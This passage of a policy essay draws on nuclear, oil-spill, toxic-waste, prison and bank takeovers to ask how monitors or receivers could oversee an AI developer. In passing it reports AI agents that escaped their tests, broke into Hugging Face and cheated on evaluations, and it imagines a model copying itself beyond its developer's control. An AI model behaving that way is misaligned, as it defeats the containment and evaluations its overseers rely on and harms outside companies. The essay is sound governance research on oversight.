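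Keeping monitors' reports secret is harder to defend. The usual reasons for doing so are that the reports contain trade secrets and that staff will speak more freely in private. In 2016 a judge ordered the release of a redacted report on the bank HSBC after a customer asked for it, but an appeal court reversed the order the following year. Tomy, one of the researchers who studied the 193 agreements, has called for more transparency, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that monitors have both a public and a private role and that the two can be reconciled.

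A monitor's public role may matter more than usual for AI. If a monitor found out how agents had escaped one developer's tests, every other developer would need to know, but a confidential report to prosecutors would not reach them. Monitors could publish a summary that left out trade secrets and working attack methods, and the settlement could require this from the start.

Gallo and colleagues identified 57 of the 59 monitors in their study and found that 86% had law degrees and 72% were former prosecutors. Few people with this background could judge whether a developer had retrained a model properly. However, the memo asks prosecutors to consider each candidate's experience in the relevant field, and monitors can hire specialists, as they already do with forensic accountants. These specialists would need the same access to models and transcripts that METR has had to negotiate.

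A legal background might even be useful for part of the work. A former prosecutor who can't train a model could still read emails and ask people what they knew, to investigate the management decisions that the outside review of OpenAI's agents didn't cover.

### When prosecutors impose a monitor now

According to the May 2025 memo, monitors can help but can also be expensive and disruptive. Prosecutors may not impose a monitor as punishment. They must consider four factors before deciding whether the benefits outweigh the expense and disruption.

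When prosecutors decide whether to impose a monitor, the most important factor is the risk that the company will commit another crime that significantly affects US interests, such as sanctions evasion or healthcare fraud. Prosecutors also ask whether an existing regulator could supervise the company adequately. If the company committed its crimes under that regulator's supervision, this counts in favour of a monitor. They also look at the compliance programme and culture at the time of the settlement, including whether the leaders responsible have left, and at whether the company has tested its new controls and can keep testing them.

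These are sensible questions, but a company can do a lot to influence the answers. Under the memo, prosecutors should consider whether consultants and auditors the company has hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary, so a company that wants to avoid a monitor has a good reason to hire its own experts first. If those experts do honest work, everyone saves money, but they have the same limits as any other advisers a company hires.

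The Justice Department has since moved further away from monitors. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that, under a March 2026 policy, companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate will not get a monitor and may avoid charges entirely. Companies that narrowly fail to qualify for this treatment get a non-prosecution agreement with no monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the usual range, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. For all other companies, Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) notes, prosecutors can still decide whether to require a monitor. In the Criminal Division, the four considerations presumably still guide that choice.

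Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reports that some existing monitorships ended early while others stayed in place. The law firm Robins Kaplan says prosecutors must now keep settlements to three years except in exceedingly rare cases. The limit saves companies money, but it leaves few chances to find out whether longer monitorships would produce more lasting change.

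Sparing companies a monitor when they come forward is a reasonable way to encourage disclosure, which matters a great deal when only the developer can see what its models did. But a developer could report a break-in promptly, hand over every record and still have no reliable way to contain its next model. The March 2026 policy would spare that developer a monitor if the break-in led to a criminal case, and if prosecutors found no crime, they would have no settlement in which to require one.

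## How do nuclear, oil-spill and toxic-waste rules divide the work?

Under American rules for nuclear reactors, oil spills and toxic waste, the responsible company usually does the repair, and a government agency decides whether the repair is good enough. Officials can supervise this work even if nobody has committed an offence, whereas prosecutors need a crime before they can impose a monitor. The Davis-Besse reactor and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill are useful cases because the agencies oversaw the repairs well at some points and badly at others.

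### A reactor that needed permission to restart

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Tubes running through the lid had cracked, and acidic cooling water had leaked out and eaten away six inches of steel, probably over several years. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. The lining was not designed to withstand the water's pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

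FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had already shut the reactor down to refuel and inspect it. *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) lists six commitments that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set out in a letter to the company on 13 March. Before restarting, FirstEnergy had to preserve the damaged parts as evidence, find the root cause, look for similar damage elsewhere in the cooling system and assess how dangerous the hole had been. It also needed the NRC's approval for its repair and testing plans, and for the restart itself.

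In April the NRC set up a special oversight panel under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for reactors shut down with serious safety or management problems. The current version, NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), describes a panel of about nine officials, including the senior inspector stationed at the plant. The procedure is especially suitable when a company is still finding out how far its problems extend. The panel lists everything the company must resolve, plans inspections to test each item, and advises in writing whether the plant is safe to restart. The head of the NRC's regional office then decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters.

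At Davis-Besse the checklist covered the lid, other equipment, safety programmes, the accuracy of FirstEnergy's records and the way managers ran the plant. The panel updated it three times. FirstEnergy investigated these problems itself. After its technical report on the corrosion, it produced seven more on management, including why staff had missed the damage and why the company's quality checks had not caught it. NRC inspectors then examined these reports, so FirstEnergy had to satisfy an outsider that it had investigated its own managers properly. After the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable role.

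The inspectors sometimes required FirstEnergy to do more work. For example, they found that it had begun searching for acid damage elsewhere without setting clear standards for what was acceptable or adequately training its own inspectors. The company corrected both problems, and the NRC checked again. The panel also held frequent public meetings and published most of its reasoning, whereas corporate monitors' reports almost always stay secret. Federal prosecutors and the NRC's own investigators looked into possible wrongdoing separately, so repairs did not have to wait for them to finish.

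The NRC considered FirstEnergy's account of the corrosion plausible but thought too much was unknown about its speed and sequence to be sure. It accepted this uncertainty partly because the company was fitting a different lid, taken from a cancelled plant in Michigan. An AI developer can also replace a faulty model, but if it trains the replacement in the same way, the new model may have the same faults.

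FirstEnergy asked for permission to restart in November 2003 and got it on 8 March 2004, two years after finding the hole. As a condition of the restart, the NRC required independent assessors to examine the plant's operations, engineering, safety culture and handling of known problems every year for five years, about twice as long as a typical corporate monitorship. The panel also stayed on after the restart. The NRC later found that the company had met the terms of the order, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

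Even this process missed some faulty valves. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports in its statement *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown* that the valves forced the plant to shut down again one day after restarting, and that they were not on the NRC's list of problems. FirstEnergy replied that it had expected to "find some issues along the way." That reply is partly fair, since a restart under close observation is a good time to discover a bad valve, but two years of inspections had concentrated on an incomplete list.

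### The regulator's own mistakes

The NRC could have found the corrosion earlier. In August 2001, after cracked tubes turned up at another plant, it asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their own tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but then compromised with the company on a mid-February shutdown.

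The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He replied that the agency's experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern in waiting a few more weeks. When FirstEnergy inspected the tubes, the cracks were within the range the experts had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the hole in the lid, so Meserve thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

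He had a point about hindsight, but much of GAO's criticism doesn't depend on it. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and even that estimate exceeded the risk the agency generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used guidance meant for licence changes and did not always follow it. It also recorded so little of its reasoning that GAO could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable.

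GAO also found problems with the inspections. NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, but did not realise what they meant or fully report them. The agency also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. An AI developer with a reputation for openness could get similarly light oversight, which might be justified until something changed inside the company.

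The NRC was far stricter once the reactor was off. Before the shutdown, its staff had to justify interrupting a working business. The Inspector General thought they were informally demanding "absolute proof" of danger, which Meserve denied. Afterwards, FirstEnergy had to show that it was ready to restart, and it lost money until it could. This is a strong argument for requiring approval before a model is restarted, because the developer then has to supply the evidence, whereas an authority that must prove a running model dangerous before stopping it will often lack the evidence.

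A regulator that missed the problem also has a reason to play down its own part. Several public interest groups petitioned for an independent review of the damage, but the NRC refused in October 2002 because it thought the review would duplicate the panel's work. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002) explains that an NRC task force was handling questions about the agency's own performance. The task force was quite self-critical, but the harshest findings came from the Inspector General and GAO, which had not taken part in the decisions. However, GAO did not review the decision to restart the reactor.

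### Who was in charge of BP's well?

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began pouring from BP's Macondo well, a mile below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. Stopping the flow took 87 days. Under American law, the party responsible for an oil spill must pay for the cleanup and, up to certain limits, for the damage, and it usually does much of the cleanup itself. A federal on-scene coordinator, in this case a Coast Guard admiral, can direct that work and must do so if the spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare.

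*Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes how BP and the government divided the work. BP's engineers wrote a detailed procedure for each attempt to control the well. Officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, reviewed it in Houston. MMS officials in Louisiana reviewed it again, and the admiral gave final approval.

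BP had the engineers and the ships, and it spent almost without limit. One contractor recalled that if a team could not jump the queue at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. MMS never had more than five people in Houston. One of them worked over 80 hours a week and still missed more than half of the BP meetings he was supposed to attend. The officials checked that each operation was safe to carry out and followed the regulations, but did not try to judge whether it would work. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

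The first big attempt was a 98-ton steel dome to collect the oil. Experts elsewhere in the industry expected icy crystals of gas and water to clog it, but no official had examined BP's plan for dealing with them. BP told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High", though a BP executive later said that the company's own engineers had put it at 50% at best. The crystals did clog the dome, and also made it float up towards the ships.

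In May the government brought in engineers from three national laboratories and a group of scientists under Steven Chu, the energy secretary. They needed weeks to learn about deep-sea wells. BP answered their questions but did not volunteer information, so the experts had to know what to ask for. METR's reviewers had a similar difficulty at OpenAI.

The government supervised BP more closely after the "top kill" failed on 28 May. BP had tried to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well. That night two officials walked into a closed BP meeting about the failure and insisted on their right to be there, which surprised BP's staff because nobody had insisted before. From 19 June BP had to submit its containment plans for a fuller review. From 8 July it also needed Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, to approve the most important steps.

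Opinions differ on how much the scientists helped. One adviser thought BP had not consistently considered worst cases until the scientists made it do so. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, thought they misunderstood engineering risk and slowed the work. There are examples to support both views. The scientists had BP fit a pressure gauge to a loose collection cap, and several laboratories then tried to interpret its readings, although the gauge was probably jammed. But the government also pushed BP to put two very accurate pressure sensors in the final cap, and these turned out to be essential.

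BP closed that cap on 15 July, and the oil stopped. The danger was that a damaged well might now leak sideways into the rock and up through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. The government and BP had therefore agreed in advance what to do at different pressures, measured in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Pressure after closing the cap | Likely meaning | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
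| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage to the well | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000–7,500 psi | Either a leak or a partly emptied reservoir | Keep closed for up to 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Low risk of a leak | Keep closed for the full 48-hour test |

The pressure was just over 6,600 psi. After 90 minutes of discussion, the science advisers agreed that the well was leaking and the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen it. BP wanted to keep it shut. Kevin Cook, another Coast Guard admiral, reminded everyone that the plan allowed a full day at this pressure. Overnight, Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, took the data from a photograph on a colleague's phone and built a model that showed how the pressure could be that low without a significant leak. The cap stayed closed and the well held.

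If the advisers had got their way that evening, oil would have flowed into the Gulf again unnecessarily. Outside experts can be wrong when the responsible company is right. In this case, it helped that both sides had settled the rules before they knew the result, and that someone independent of BP had the data and the skill to check it. An AI developer and a regulator could likewise agree, before they test a repaired model, which results would delay its return.

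### How big was the spill?

BP was much less trustworthy about the size of the spill. On 24 April, BP and the Coast Guard announced a leak of up to 1,000 barrels a day. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a paper by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, tentatively traces this figure to BP, which gave no supporting documents. A government scientist who thought the figure far too low sent colleagues a "very rough" estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. He meant it as a warning, but it became the official figure for the next month.

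On 12 May BP released thirty seconds of underwater video. Within a day three outside scientists had used it to estimate the flow from the larger of the two leaks, one of them by tracking billows in the plume with software. Their estimates, which assumed that half of the flow was gas, ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day. BP said that nobody could measure the flow accurately. The government later estimated that the flow in early May was about 60,000 barrels a day.

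BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, as well as to manslaughter and environmental crimes, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. It admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents and manipulated estimates to make the leak look smaller, while its engineers were calculating significantly higher rates. In a separate case about statements to investors, the SEC (2012), the American securities regulator, alleged that BP had reported a leak of 5,000 barrels a day when its internal data allowed for as many as 146,000. BP paid $525 million to settle.

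A company in BP's position has good financial reasons to give a low estimate of a spill's size, because fines can depend on how many barrels escape and a smaller spill worries investors less. But the government also understated the problem. PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010) reports the commission's finding that the White House budget office had refused to let government scientists publish their worst-case estimates. Officials could also have asked outside scientists for help sooner.

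The low flow estimate may have delayed the repair. Tooms recalled that the top kill was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were escaping, and several government scientists later thought the strong flow was the most likely reason it failed. At the time, BP's main explanation was that parts deep in the well had collapsed. That explanation made sealing the top of the well look too dangerous, so BP and the government put it off for several weeks. Federal responders maintain that the low estimates did not hurt their operations. The cap also might not have been ready much sooner.

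OpenAI's failure also turned out to be larger than first known. Nothing suggests that OpenAI falsified its count, but what happened at BP is a good reason not to let the responsible company do the counting alone. Outsiders could estimate the oil spill from satellite pictures and half a minute of video, but to measure an AI incident they would usually need the developer's transcripts and network logs, so a regulator would have to secure those early.

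### When may a polluter clean up its own site?

Under Superfund, the American programme for the most contaminated toxic-waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may let a polluter carry out the cleanup if it finds that the polluter will do so "properly and promptly". This test concerns the company's expected performance, so a company that is fully to blame for the pollution can still do the cleanup. The EPA chooses the remedy and supervises the work.

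GAO's *Superfund* (2009) explains that if a polluter won't cooperate, the EPA can compel it to clean up, or can do the work itself and make the company repay the cost. A company that defies an order without good reason may also owe a penalty of up to three times what the government spends. Most companies would presumably rather control the work and its cost than repay the government for doing it.

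The threat of a public takeover is credible only if the agency can afford to do the cleanup. The Congressional Research Service describes a trust fund that pays for sites where the polluters have disappeared or cannot pay. Special taxes on industry supported the fund until the end of 1995, and Congress began to bring them back in 2021. In between, general taxes had to cover more of the cost. Probst (2018), in testimony to a House committee, showed that funding for government-led construction at these sites fell between 2002 and 2017. Projects probably took longer and some sites were probably never listed for cleanup, though such effects are hard to see. A polluter that knows the agency is short of money may also hold out for better terms.

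Simple averages would be a misleading way to judge whether companies or the government do these cleanups better, because the government tends to lead where the polluter is bankrupt, missing or unwilling. Company-led sites have an owner with money and some readiness to cooperate, so their cleanups might finish sooner even if the company's engineers were no better. A lower cost would also be hard to interpret, because a company could save money through efficiency or by cleaning less thoroughly. A fair study would have to compare sites with similar contamination and similarly solvent owners, and measure how much pollution remained afterward.

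Federal site managers blame some slow cleanups on long negotiations with polluters and on handovers of responsibility between the EPA and the companies partway through. The fast cleanups are mostly at sites with simple contamination and few such disputes. Changing the leader can therefore delay a cleanup even when the new leader is more competent.

### What AI regulators would need

The Coast Guard could refuse BP's plans from the first day, but this power achieved little until people arrived who could understand the plans. The NRC had both authority and engineers, but still missed the corrosion while the reactor was running. An AI regulator would need technical staff, the power to keep a system off, and a way to get the work done if the developer could not or would not do it.

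AISI and METR, for example, have technical staff, but such staff are few and mostly lack authority. METR's team at Anthropic has some of the access of a resident nuclear inspector, but it is there by invitation, whereas FirstEnergy could not ask the NRC's inspectors to leave. Hiring will also be difficult. One MMS employee said the agency struggled to attract the best people because oil companies paid much more. The gap between government and AI salaries is probably wider.

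The power to halt is weaker still. OpenAI approved its own restarts in July and October. Some regulators can restrict the sale of a model, but sales restrictions do little to prevent an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

AI has no equivalent of the Superfund trust fund to pay for a takeover, and few organisations could do the work. Like the MMS employees, a government would probably have to hire one of the responsible company's competitors. During the oil spill, BP thought its rivals had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed. One industry participant in the government's conference calls said companies worried about their own legal liability and rarely saw BP's private data. Rival AI developers would have the same worries, and the responsible developer would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets.

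Most AI systems are easier to stop than an oil well. Once a developer cuts a model's access to computers, the model can do no further damage, though earlier damage may still need repair. In most cases a regulator could therefore follow the NRC's approach at Davis-Besse and keep the system off until the company's own engineers have fixed the problems to the regulator's satisfaction. A replacement operator would matter more if the developer had collapsed or refused to do the work.

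An AI system that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would be more like the Macondo well, because the harm would continue while people argued about how to stop it. In 2010 the government took more than a month to assemble people who could supervise BP effectively, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of getting back online.

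## What happens when an outsider takes over completely?

During the oil spill, the government gave BP orders but never replaced its managers with a receiver. American courts have occasionally appointed receivers to run prisons, and regulators do the same with failing banks. The prison takeovers took years to arrange and have continued for a long time, whereas regulators seized and sold Silicon Valley Bank in just over two weeks.

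### How a receiver gets power

A federal judge can appoint a receiver under the court's general power to enforce its orders. In prison cases, this usually follows a long series of failures. Prisoners sue over conditions that violate the Constitution, and the government loses or promises reforms in a settlement. The judge appoints a monitor, issues more detailed orders when the reforms stall, and may hold the government in contempt for disobeying them.

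Before appointing a receiver, judges ask whether people face serious and immediate harm, whether milder measures have failed, and whether more orders would only cause more delay. They also consider whether the current leaders are willing and able to comply, and whether a receiver could do better. In prison lawsuits, a 1996 law requires any remedy to go no further than necessary and to intrude as little as possible. Judges are reluctant partly because a receiver spends public money without answering to voters. The court also becomes responsible for the results and has few options left if the receiver fails.

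Courts still occasionally appoint receivers. KTVU's *California prisons' mental health programs put into rare receivership* describes a judge's decision to give the state's prison mental health care its own receiver. Clarke (2026), in *Federal Court Places Medical Care in Arizona Prisons Under Receivership*, reports a similar order from February. Judges can appoint a receiver within days if a regulator suspects fraud and fears that the owners will hide the money, but that receiver mainly protects assets.

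### Medical care in California's prisons

By 1999 California's 33 prisons held about 160,000 people, seven times as many as twenty years earlier. Prisoners sued over their medical care in 2001, and the state settled the next year. LAO (2023), the state legislature's fiscal adviser, estimates that California budgeted an extra $194 million over five years to address the problems. Even so, the state admitted in 2005 that poor care was needlessly killing a prisoner every six to seven days. The state's own expert witness said the prisons had historically hired any doctor with "a license, a pulse, and a pair of shoes", as quoted in *A case for revisiting peer review* (Hill, Martelli and Kuo, 2018).

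Judge Thelton Henderson appointed a receiver in February 2006. The order suspended the prison secretary's authority over medical care and let the receiver hire and fire medical staff, sign contracts and set the medical budget. The receiver could ask the court to waive any state law or contract that got in the way. The state had to pay, and legislators still voted on the money, but the receiver could ask the judge to overrule them.

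The receiver quickly used these powers to make changes that a monitor could not have ordered. In 2006 he raised medical salaries by 5% to 64% without the usual union negotiations, and base pay for doctors rose from $150,000 to as much as $300,000. The receivership also created about 200 senior medical posts.

*Analysis of 2015 Inmate Death Reviews in the California Correctional Healthcare System* (Imai, 2016) reports a large fall in deaths that better care might have prevented. The table shows this alongside other measures of deaths and cost, with rates per 100,000 prisoners and spending in 2022 dollars.

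| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths judged preventable or possibly preventable | 66 in 2006 | 12 in 2015 |
| Rate of such deaths | 38.5 in 2006 | 9.3 in 2015 |
| Yearly rate of natural deaths, adjusted for age | 138.7 in 1998–2006 | 106.4 in 2007–2009 |
| Rate of all deaths, not adjusted for age | 248 in 2006 | 276 in 2015 |
| Medical spending per prisoner | $7,400 in 2005–06 | $32,700 in 2021–22 |
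| Health care posts per 100 prisoners | About 3 in 2005–06 | About 15 in 2021–22 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because Imai was a consultant to the receivership and a committee chosen by its medical executives decided which deaths were preventable. A receiver has much the same reason as any manager to report success. The receivership dropped the measure in 2018. Imai (2019) explains in *Analysis of 2018 Inmate Mortality Reviews in the California Correctional Healthcare System* that the measure had no fixed criteria, and cites a study of hospital deaths in which reviewers agreed only 34% of the time. More lenient grading probably can't explain the whole fall, since definitely preventable deaths went from 18 to none, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

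The age-adjusted figures are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the care. Hill and colleagues found a single clear drop, in 2007. They credit the testing and replacement of bad doctors, which came before most of the receiver's other reforms. Hill had led those other reforms and had been sceptical of pursuing individual doctors, so this conclusion didn't support his earlier view. But the study covers measures from before and after the takeover, so the receiver may not deserve all the credit.

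The drop in overcrowding also makes the later improvement hard to interpret. In 2009 a separate panel of judges ordered the state to cut its prison population from about 188% of design capacity to 137.5%, which it did by February 2015. The steepest fall in preventable deaths came after the prisons had become much less crowded.

More recent figures are worse. *Analysis of 2024 California Correctional Health Care Services Mortality Reviews* (Imai, 2025) reports an overall death rate of 443 per 100,000 in 2024, the highest since the takeover apart from the first year of COVID-19. Prisoners were older on average than in 2015, but the homicide rate was also the highest since 2006, and drug overdoses were the leading cause of death. The receiver runs the clinics and offers addiction treatment, while the state still manages the guards, who are responsible for keeping out drugs and stopping fights.

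Total medical spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion a year. Much of the increase presumably paid for care that the state should have provided all along, rather than for the receivership itself. The receiver's programme of 31 building projects has also run late. It was due to finish in 2017 and should now finish in 2027.

### Twenty years of handing back control

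LAist's *Judge to end California prisons' oversight by federal receiver* reports that Henderson said in 2012 that the end of the receivership appeared "to be in sight". Three years later he told the receiver to start returning prisons one at a time. The receiver considers about 25 indicators of care at each prison, including ratings from the state's inspector general, and can take a prison back if its care gets worse. By late 2023 the receiver had returned 21 prisons.

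*Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (Kelso, 2026) reports that 31 prisons had been returned by June, three of which have since closed. Kelso, the current receiver, still had three to return, and Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom* gives the same number for October.

The California Health Care Facility, which treats some of the sickest prisoners, was one of the latest prisons to return to state control, in March. The inspector general rated its care inadequate during the same reporting period. The LAO had thought the receiver unlikely to return a prison with that rating. Kelso may have had good reasons, but after twenty years the standard for handing back control still seems to depend heavily on the receiver's judgement.

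The receiver must also return the statewide functions, such as managing medical staff. The case can end only after the state has then kept control of everything for a year, so it can't end before late 2027.

### A narrower takeover at Rikers Island

In 2015 New York City settled a lawsuit about violence by guards in its Rikers Island jails and accepted a monitor. The Legal Aid Society, which represents the prisoners, counts more than 50 reports by the monitor and four further court orders. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions of her orders and found that the jails were more violent than when the settlement began.

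The city then proposed to lead its own remediation. JURIST's *US federal court strips New York City of control over Rikers Island* reports that the city wanted its jail commissioner to be the "compliance director". Swain chose an outside "remediation manager" instead. In January 2026, fourteen months after the contempt ruling, Swain (2026) named Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons. Deml must fix the jail within seven years, according to Prison Legal News' *Judge Orders Rikers Manager Must Fix Jail in Seven Years Or Less* (2026).

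Law360 compares the manager's "broad powers" to those of a receiver, while Epicenter NYC considers the job less than a full receivership. The city still appoints a commissioner, who is supposed to work with Deml. Deml's authority covers the 18 violations, and he must return each area to the city once it has met its goals and kept meeting them.

*The Remediation Action Plan* (Remediation Management Team, July 2026) sets out Deml's first year of work. His team of about a dozen includes four people with decades of experience in other jails and prisons. The team counted 130 fires and 2,978 fights between January and May. Deml, whose own appointment added another authority over the jails, complains that the mayor, the city council, two oversight boards, the courts and others each control some part of them and nobody is responsible for the whole.

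Relations soon became strained. In September the monitor, Steve Martin, accused the jail department of trying to "evade transparency" (Kost, 2026, *NYC jail reform seemed on track*). This surprised people who follow Rikers, because Martin had earlier praised the new leadership's cooperation. A few weeks later he reported that the department "remains in a state of crisis" (Kost, 2026, *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board*). *An 'ongoing risk of harm' on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* (Lau, 2026) reports another warning from December.

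Ten months is too soon to judge Deml's work. But Martin's complaint shows that staff can still hide things from a court's agents after the court has taken some power away from their managers. Scripps News' *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail* (2026) reports that the city plans to close Rikers by 2032. If the city keeps to that plan, the jails could close before Deml's seven years are up.

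### How regulators took over a bank in a weekend

On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank after it announced a large loss. They had requested about $100 billion more for the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, as receiver.

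On Sunday the government promised to cover every deposit, including the large majority that exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit. By Monday the FDIC had moved the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank, a temporary bank under its control, and left the shareholders' claims in the old bank. It installed Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as chief executive. To keep the staff, it offered them 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay. On 26 March another bank, First Citizens, agreed to buy most of the business.

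The FDIC could move this fast because it didn't need to win a lawsuit first. In 1987, Congress had given it the power to create bridge banks. It had permanent staff whose job was to close failed banks, and it had handled about 500 failures between 2008 and 2014. It also had a fund of about $128 billion, built up from charges on banks.

Large banks also have to write resolution plans, which explain how a receiver could keep the essential parts running and sell them. A plan identifies the staff, computer systems and outside suppliers the bank can't do without. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan only in December 2022, three months before it failed, so its plan probably mattered less than the money, the staff and the legal powers.

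Even with this preparation, the FDIC had to improvise. Its first arrangement gave customers prompt access only to their insured deposits, and an auction that weekend failed to find a buyer for the whole bank. The FDIC at first expected the failure to cost its fund about $20 billion.

The FDIC also had an easier technical job than a receiver at an AI developer would have. The bridge bank had to keep accounts open and find a buyer, and many people already know how to run a bank. A receiver at an AI developer might have to work out why the developer's product had attacked another company.

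### Could a receiver run a frontier developer?

If a court put a receiver in charge of a frontier developer, as a California statute may allow in some cases, the court would struggle to find a suitable person. Deml could recruit experts from other prison systems, but most people with the right AI experience work for a frontier developer or own shares in one. A retired executive could handle contracts and payroll, with a technical deputy from a university or a government testing body.

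A takeover could also make it easier to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them has most of what they need to run the model. Handing the company's records to a receiver would give new people access to the weights. The risk would probably be highest in the first day or two, when staff might get conflicting instructions from the old and new managers, and an angry employee might decide to keep a copy.

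The receiver could reduce this risk by leaving the weights where they are. The order could let the receiver decide who has access to the weights without giving the receiver's staff copies, and could require two people to approve every transfer. The existing security team would have to stay, at least at first. The judge would need to seal the technical parts of the receiver's reports, which are normally public, and rule out selling the weights to the highest bidder.

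An outsider could find it even harder to keep the staff. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job and was ready to hire his colleagues too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

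The OpenAI crisis shows that employees can defeat a change of control within days, even when the new leadership is legally in the right. A receiver may face less resistance, though. OpenAI's directors gave the staff very little explanation, whereas a receiver would arrive with a judge's findings about a failure everyone already knew about. The crisis also threatened the employees' upcoming sale of shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. And we don't know how many employees would have left, because the board gave in first.

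Still, a receiver could not force anyone to stay. Courts don't order people to keep working for an employer, and California generally refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Rival developers would start making offers immediately. The receiver could offer more money, as the FDIC did and California did for its prison doctors, but AI researchers often get much of their pay in shares, which might lose most of their value in a takeover. Replacing that pay could be very expensive.

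Customers might notice a takeover less than the staff would. Running a finished model takes computers, electricity and engineers to maintain the servers, so the service wouldn't stop right away if most of the researchers who train new models left. A receiver could therefore keep the products running but fail to repair the model, because the researchers who understood the fault had gone.

Keeping the products running also takes cash. Frontier developers spend heavily on computing, and some depend on investors to cover their losses. Those investors may not want to fund a company they no longer control. The FDIC had its own fund, and the law stops a failed bank's suppliers from cancelling contracts just because a receiver has been appointed. Without similar protection, a cloud provider might be free to cut off an AI developer when a receiver takes over.

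Governments could prepare for some of this by requiring developers to write resolution plans. A plan would list every place where the weights are stored, the people needed to keep the models running safely, the contracts a takeover might break, and how to shut everything down. It could also set aside money for bonuses to key staff. A regulator could rehearse the takeover with the company once a year. The plan would be useful even if the developer just ran out of money, and writing it would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. But it would not provide the experienced staff that the FDIC had, and if failures are rare, few people will get much practice at handling them.

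### Taking over one function

A court may need to take over only part of the company. California's receiver took charge of medical care while the state kept running the prisons, and Deml's powers are similarly limited. At an AI developer, a receiver could take over only internal testing or only the decision to release a model.

A receiver for internal testing would decide which tests could run, what containment they needed and when they could restart after a failure. The testing staff would report to the receiver, who could hire, dismiss and spend within that department. The chief executive would keep running the rest of the company, so employees would have less reason to revolt, customers would see little change and the weights could stay where they were. At OpenAI, a receiver who controlled only releases could not have stopped the cybersecurity evaluations from restarting on 7 July, but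 a receiver for internal testing could have refused to restart them until someone had tried to break out of the rebuilt server.

California's prison overdose deaths suggest how an outside takeover could go wrong. The receiver there can treat addiction but can't search visitors or discipline guards. Similarly, a receiver who controlled only testing at OpenAI might have kept finding agents that cheated, without being able to change the training that had rewarded them for it.

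Managers could also move risky work out of the receiver's reach, perhaps by relabeling a test as training. The court order would therefore have to define the function the receiver controls by what the agents can do, for instance by covering any run where a model writes and runs code with its safety filters off. It would also have to guarantee the receiver's budget and access to computers, since the old managers would otherwise control both.

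Even a narrow receivership would come too late to contain an attack if the court followed the same steps as at Rikers. Receivership would make more sense for a developer that had repeatedly failed and ignored its monitor. A takeover within hours would need something like the FDIC's powers, with staff and money already in place.

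## Who can now put a monitor or receiver into an AI developer?

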